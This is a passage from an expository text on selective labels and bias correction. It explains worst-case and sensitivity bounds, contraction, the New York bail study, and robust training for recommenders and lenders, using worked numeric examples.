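If tastes change, there may be no single true value for a correction to recover. The listener's taste for jazz was 0.2 before the recommendations and 0.72 after them, and with a different recommender it might have stayed at 0.2. Even a random sample would measure tastes that earlier recommendations had already influenced. The analyst therefore has to specify the history of exposure when defining the target quantity, for example as the like rate among users after a year with the current system. To compare two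 systems this way, the analyst has to assign users to them at random and wait, because a log of one system reflects only the tastes that developed under it.

### Retraining on accepted cases

Published predictions can change behaviour in a similar way. If a bank is known to favour applicants with few credit cards, some people will cancel theirs. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that affect the population they predict. Researchers usually look for a *stable* model, one that best fits the population resulting from its own use. If people react mildly enough, repeated retraining on complete data leads to such a model, although it can be far from the best possible.

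A lender doesn't have complete data, since it learns only whether the applicants it accepted repay. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can then end up as far from the stable model as the set of possible models allows. Their example needs no change in behaviour at all:

1. Every applicant would repay. A feature x is 1 for 10% of them and −1 for the rest.
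2. The model has one parameter θ, which can be anything from 0 to, say, 5. It predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function, and the lender accepts applicants with a prediction of at least 50%.
3. With complete data, the best value is θ = 0, because any higher value makes the predictions worse for 90% of applicants. The prediction is then 50% for everyone, and the lender accepts them all.
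4. If the lender starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only the 10% with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to 5. The predictions become 99.3% for x = 1 and 0.7% for x = −1.

From then on, the lender rejects 90% of its applicants, even though all of them would have repaid, and every loan it makes appears to confirm the model. The model is deliberately too simple to represent a population in which everyone repays. The example shows that the damage has no general limit, but not how large it usually is.

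Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data and assuming that their repayment rates are close to those of similar accepted applicants. For example, if the rate changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score, and 60% of accepted applicants with a certain score repay, then between 45% and 75% of rejected applicants one unit below them would repay. Training uses a cautious error estimate that allows for the worst case in this range. They prove that the resulting models stay within a limited distance of the stable model, but do not prove that the models converge.

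A lending simulation tested the method with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Credit scores rose for applicants who were likely to repay and fell for the others. The method came closer to the stable model than any alternative that also had no access to the missing labels. Adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped a model trained only on accepted applicants. A doubly robust method failed entirely, probably because the lender used a fixed threshold, which gives rejected applicants zero probability of being accepted.

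In this simulation, raising or lowering the assumed limit of 15 points by half left the average prediction error unchanged at 0.336. However, a lender can't learn the limit from accepted applicants alone. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group that the lender had accepted at random.

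## Bounds when selection depends on unrecorded factors

Lenders observe repayment only for the loans they grant. Similarly, courts learn whether a defendant returns for trial or commits another crime in the meantime only if a judge releases the defendant. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels* because earlier decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

The people who made those decisions often knew things that the data omit. A judge, for example, sees how a defendant behaves in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, give the invented example of judges who notice gang tattoos and never release a young defendant with one. If the data include age but not tattoos, all the young defendants with known outcomes have no tattoos. A model trained on them could seriously underestimate the risk of releasing the young defendants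 who were detained.

Weighting, outcome models and doubly robust estimates are all biased when selection depends on unrecorded factors. A shadow variable or an instrument may help, but analysts often have neither. They can still calculate the range of values the target quantity could take given the data.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from 1989 onwards. The analyst first gives every missing case the lowest possible outcome, then the highest. In the running example without its group column, the opinions of 500 users are missing. The true like rate is 37% (370 out of 1,000) if none of these users would like the item, and 87% (870 out of 1,000) if all of them would.

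The range is 50 points wide because half of the opinions are missing, and a larger log of the same kind would not narrow it. The calculation assumes nothing about why people are missing from the log, but it needs outcomes with a known minimum and maximum. It therefore gives no upper limit for, say, the average amount customers would spend.

Knowing the groups doesn't narrow the range either. In group A, 50 opinions are missing, so the like rate is between 72% and 82%. In group B, 450 are missing, so the like rate is between 2% and 92%. The lower limits again average 37% and the upper limits 87%. The breakdown does show that nearly all the uncertainty is about group B.

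### Limiting the hidden selection

The worst cases are often implausible, so a *sensitivity analysis* instead assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors can affect selection. Suppose users who would like the item enter the log with propensity p and the others with propensity q, and let r be the ratio p/q.

1. The 370 recorded likes represent 370/p users, and the 130 dislikes represent 130/q users.
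2. The like rate is therefore (370/p) / (370/p + 130/q).
3. Multiplying the top and bottom by p gives 370 / (370 + 130r).

| Ratio r | True like rate |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 85.1% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 58.7% |
| 2.85 | 50% |
| 4.85 | 37% |

The like rate falls as r rises, so the limits on r give the ends of the range. If users who like the item are between half and twice as likely to enter the log as other users, the like rate is between 370/630 = 58.7% and 370/435 = 85.1%. Ratios outside the table are impossible because one of the two propensities would exceed 1, which is why limiting r this way raises the lower end by almost 22 points but lowers the upper end by only 2.

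The rate reaches 50% when 130r equals 370, so r is about 2.85. To claim that most users like the item, an analyst therefore has to argue that r is below this threshold. In the running example, r equals the threshold, because the log contains 74% of the users who like the item and 26% of the others. The range given by the limit of 2 excludes the true value, even though that limit looks cautious.

Recorded features narrow these bounds, although they didn't narrow the worst-case bounds. If the operator has the group column, the limit of 2 only has to cover selection within each group. Group B's like rate is then between 10/90 = 11% and 10/30 = 33%. The log alone puts group A's rate between 72% and 82%, a narrower range than the limit gives. The overall range is 42% to 58%, which contains the true rate.

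The same numerical limit can mean different things. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how much the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and recorded cases with the same features. With a factor of 2, the range from 58.7% to 85.1% then applies only to the 500 missing users, and the overall rate is between 66% and 80%. The factor would have to be about 8.1 for the overall range to include the true rate of 50%.

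The ends of a range also have sampling error. With 500 ratings, the standard error of the 58.7% is about 2.5 points.

### Comparing lenient and strict deciders

Courts and banks usually have many decision-makers, some more lenient than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses these differences in a method called *contraction*, which compares an algorithm with human decision-makers without guessing any missing outcomes.

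Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 fail to appear.

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Simulate jailing the 100 with the highest risk, which leaves 800 released, as with the strict judge.
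4. Count the failures among the remaining 800. If 45 of the 100 had failed to appear, 105 failures remain.

The algorithm's choices would have led to 105 failures, compared with 120 under the strict judge. The simulation starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and only jails some of them, so the analyst knows what all 900 did. Simulating the release of someone the lenient judge jailed would require an outcome that the data doesn't contain.

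The method requires that cases be assigned to judges at random, or close to it, so that the judges' defendants are comparable. The judges must also differ in leniency. The analyst can't evaluate release rates above the lenient judge's 90%, and the estimate is imprecise if that judge decided few cases.

A subtler problem is that the 105 failures depend on the decisions of both the lenient judge and the algorithm. If that judge is unusually good at noticing danger signs missing from the data, the algorithm would do worse on its own.

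*Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) applies contraction to phone sales, where nobody learns whether a customer would have bought something if the salesperson had stayed on the line. The simulation starts with the calls of the salespeople who gave up least often. A fine-tuned language model predicted from the first 90 seconds of each transcript whether the call would fail, and the simulation ended the least promising calls first. Comparing the results with the other salespeople's decisions suggested that salespeople mispredict which calls will succeed.

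Differences between deciders can also narrow worst-case bounds. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two loan officers. The first grants 500 loans, of which 370 are repaid, so the repayment rate among all applicants is between 37% and 87%. The second grants 900 loans, of which 700 are repaid, so the rate is between 70% and 80%. Because applicants were assigned at random, the rate must lie in both ranges, apart from chance, so the second officer's decisions narrow the range from 50 percentage points to 10.

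*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of deciders as an instrument. The deciders must differ in how they decide cases with the same recorded features, and their assignment must be unrelated to unrecorded factors, which random assignment ensures. The decider must also affect the outcome only through the decision. This condition would fail if one loan officer gave borrowers advice that helped them repay.

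### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction to study bail decisions in New York City. The figures below come from the 2017 working paper rather than the final version, which appeared in 2018. Under New York law, judges are supposed to base these decisions only on the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside 203,338 cases for a final check and split the rest into 443,751 for training and 110,938 for testing. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model of many small decision trees on the released defendants, using age, current charge and criminal record.

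Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges may have predicted risk badly, or they may have considered jail so harmful that they accepted high risks. Contraction can distinguish these explanations. If judges differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release.

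A courthouse received similar defendants on a given weekday of a given month whichever judge was working, although judges were not formally assigned at random. The researchers compared judges within 577 groups of cases that shared a courthouse, weekday and month, each with at least five judges, and sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

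That second fifth could have made all its additional detentions among the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only about a third came from that group. The additional detentions raised its detention rate by 6.6 percentage points and reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. By following the algorithm's ranking, it could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 2.8 points, or a 20.1% reduction with the full 6.6 points.

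Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether the lenient judges were unusually good at screening out dangerous defendants. They trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then used it to predict outcomes for defendants released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges were better at screening, the model would have predicted too few failures among the stricter judges' defendants. Its predictions matched the actual outcomes well.

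Fully replacing the judges' ranking with the algorithm's would also release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that these defendants would have failed to appear at the same rate as released defendants with similar features. On that assumption, the algorithm would reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the detention rate from 26.4% to 15.4% without more failures.

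To test the assumption, they calculated a worst case in which the lenient judges made no unnecessary detentions, so everyone those judges jailed would have failed to appear. The algorithm still kept 58.3% of its reduction in failures to appear, leaving a reduction of about 14%, and 44.2% of its reduction in detention, leaving about 18%. The result holds up fairly well because most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and their outcomes are known.

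These figures assume that judges would follow the algorithm. Judges may care about more than court attendance, but in the simulation the new ranking also reduced rearrests for violent crime by 15%. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour.

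### Training against the worst propensities

A recommender can also prepare for hidden factors during training. Ding and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2022, the *Robust Deconfounder*, which *PUID* describes and extends. It starts from a propensity p estimated from recorded features and assumes that the odds of being recorded differ from the estimate by at most a factor Γ. The correct weight for a recorded case is then between

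1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p − 1)

| Estimated propensity | Usual weight | Lowest weight, Γ = 2 | Highest weight, Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 | 19 |

Training then alternates between finding the weights within these ranges that make the recommender's estimated error largest and adjusting the recommender to reduce that error.

With inverse propensity scoring (IPS), the largest error always comes from giving every case its highest weight, because each case's error is zero or more. The method amounts to ordinary weighted training with more emphasis on rarely recorded cases. With doubly robust training, the weights multiply the difference between each case's actual and predicted error. A case gets its highest weight if its actual error is larger than predicted and its lowest weight if its actual error is smaller.

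The Robust Deconfounder uses the same limit Γ on the influence of hidden factors for every user-item pair. *PUID* argues that these factors probably matter less for users with detailed profiles than for users with little recorded data. It therefore estimates a separate limit for each pair, based on how well the recorded features predict whether the log contains that pair. If they predict it well, the method assumes that hidden factors have little influence.

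This rule is itself an assumption. If a system chose displays at random, features would predict its choices badly even though no hidden factor influenced them. Conversely, a hidden factor that affects selection in only a few cases can still cause a large bias if those cases have extreme outcomes.

Worst-case training can also make a recommender less accurate when the hidden factors are weak. A variant of *PUID* uses a pretrained recommender as a reference to reduce this loss. *PUID* reports better results than earlier methods on three datasets, but such tests can't show whether the chosen bounds were correct.

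### Comparisons that hold for any missing outcomes

Comparing two models may not require knowing how good either one is, but missing outcomes can still make it impossible to tell which is better. In an example from Mansouri, the data contain outcomes for 25% of cases, half of them zeros and half ones. A model that always predicts zero and a model that always predicts one are each wrong in half of the recorded cases. If all the missing outcomes are zeros, the first model is wrong in 12.5% of all cases and the second in 87.5%. If they are all ones, these error rates are reversed.

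Similar models are much easier to rank. Suppose a lender has outcomes for 500 of 1,000 applicants, and model A makes 100 errors on them while model B makes 130. In total, A could make between 100 and 600 errors and B between 130 and 630, so the ranges overlap almost completely. But suppose the models also make the same prediction for 480 of the other 500 applicants. They are then right or wrong together on those 480. Even if A is wrong and B is right on all of the remaining 20, A still makes 10 fewer errors in total, so A is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

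*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) applies this principle to models that also output confidence levels. It calculates the smallest and largest possible difference between two models' scores across all values the missing outcomes could take, and picks a model only if that model scores better in every case. Calculating a separate range for each model's score is also valid, but identifies the better model less often.

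*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) compares an algorithm with every possible alternative. A regulator may ask whether a lender could use an algorithm that is more accurate for two groups of applicants and no less fair. Suppose unfairness is the difference between the groups' approval rates, and accuracy is the share of correct decisions. The regulator can calculate the approval rates exactly, because they don't depend on who would have repaid. Without assumptions about selection, however, the regulator can calculate only a range for accuracy.

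The paper gives a test of whether any values of the missing outcomes would make the current algorithm impossible to improve on. If there are none, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If the data are missing at random (MAR) and all propensities are above a fixed minimum, which is slightly stronger than full support, the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness can be recovered exactly, for any measure of either, and estimated using inverse propensity weights. The paper is a preliminary version without applications to real data.

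### Choosing which outcomes to collect

If a range is too wide to support a decision, collecting a few more outcomes may narrow it considerably. To compare models A and B, only the 20 applicants on whom the models disagree are worth investigating.

Mansouri works out the best choice when the target quantity is the average error in the worst cases, such as the 5% of applicants for whom a model's predictions are most wrong. For a given model and a fixed threshold for large errors, the value of finding out one missing outcome is proportional to

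(range of the outcome's probability under the limit) × (difference that the outcome makes to the error above the threshold)

Suppose three rejected applicants have the features shown below. The error is the distance between the prediction and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), and the threshold is 0.6. The rejected applicants' odds of repayment can differ from those of similar accepted applicants by up to a factor of 2.

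| | Predicted repayment | Repayment rate of similar accepted applicants | Possible range | Error above threshold if they default | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% to 67% | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant 2 | 95% | 90% | 82% to 95% | 0.35 | 0.045 |
| Applicant 3 | 95% | 70% | 54% to 82% | 0.35 | 0.100 |

The first applicant's outcome is the most uncertain, but learning it has no value because the error is 0.5 in either case. The lender should investigate the third applicant first. If some outcomes cost more to collect than others, the lender should divide each outcome's value by its cost.

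Mansouri took loans with known repayment outcomes and hid some of them to test the rule. Collecting about 16% of the hidden outcomes in the recommended order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The calculation assumes that the contribution of the collected outcomes is known exactly and that the limit still holds for the outcomes that remain hidden. In practice, small samples add some sampling error.

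### Justifying the limit

The log can't show which limit is right, since every ratio from 0.43 to 4.85 fits the 500 ratings equally well. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) recommends choosing limits based on knowledge of the field or an empirical strategy, and reporting the resulting ranges instead of a single number.

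An analyst can also report the value that would overturn a conclusion, such as the ratio of 2.85. Readers can judge whether that value is plausible by comparing it with the effect of ignoring a recorded feature. If the operator has the group column and ignores it, the ratio between the propensities of users who like the item and those who don't is 2.85. If ignoring any of the other features would give a ratio of at most 1.3, a hidden factor would have to be as influential as the group to overturn the conclusion. This comparison doesn't prove that the conclusion holds, because the log may omit the most important factor.

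Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, criticise the search for the smallest violation of assumptions that would overturn a result, because that violation may be unrealistic, such as a population with higher family incomes but lower education levels. They propose averaging over many possible violations, weighted by probabilities based on health surveys, medical databases and earlier studies. In an application to diabetes treatments, the average sensitivity differed substantially from the worst case. Such evidence is easier to find for the mix of people in a population than for hidden selection, which no database measures directly.

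Partial knowledge of the selection process can replace a numerical limit. For example, if the operator in the running example knows each rater's group but not the groups' sizes, the overall like rate must lie between the two groups' rates of 20% and 80%.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) applies this idea to the error of a model trained on, for example, one hospital's patients. The analyst weights the data by the variables whose distribution in the whole population is known, such as income and education. The method uses population averages to identify the other variables that affect selection, such as disability, and assumes the least favourable values for them. It avoids arbitrary limits, but the hospital's data must include every variable that affects selection. An unrecorded factor can still make the true error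 larger than the bound.

Experts can estimate missing outcomes directly. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, in many cases because doctors withdrew life support. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery by choosing one of seven ranges.

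Models that performed similarly on patients with known outcomes gave quite different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Training a model to agree more with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. An analyst could use the experts' lowest and highest estimates as bounds, but the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

Records of why each case is missing can justify different bounds for different cases. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, recommend such records for drug research, where models that predict whether a compound is safe learn only from compounds that reached testing. If chemists excluded every compound with a certain warning sign, no weighting can recover the missing results, and a range may be better than a poorly supported estimate. If they abandoned a compound because they couldn't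 produce it, though, the failure may have nothing to do with its safety. An analyst could reasonably set narrow bounds for that compound and wide bounds for one dropped after an early sign of toxicity.

The most direct justification for a limit is a random sample. The earlier sample of 200 users gave propensities of 0.74 and 0.26, a ratio of 2.85. The operator can use this ratio as a guide for items it has not sampled if users decide in a similar way whether to rate them. Valdrighi and colleagues similarly took their limit from randomly accepted applicants.
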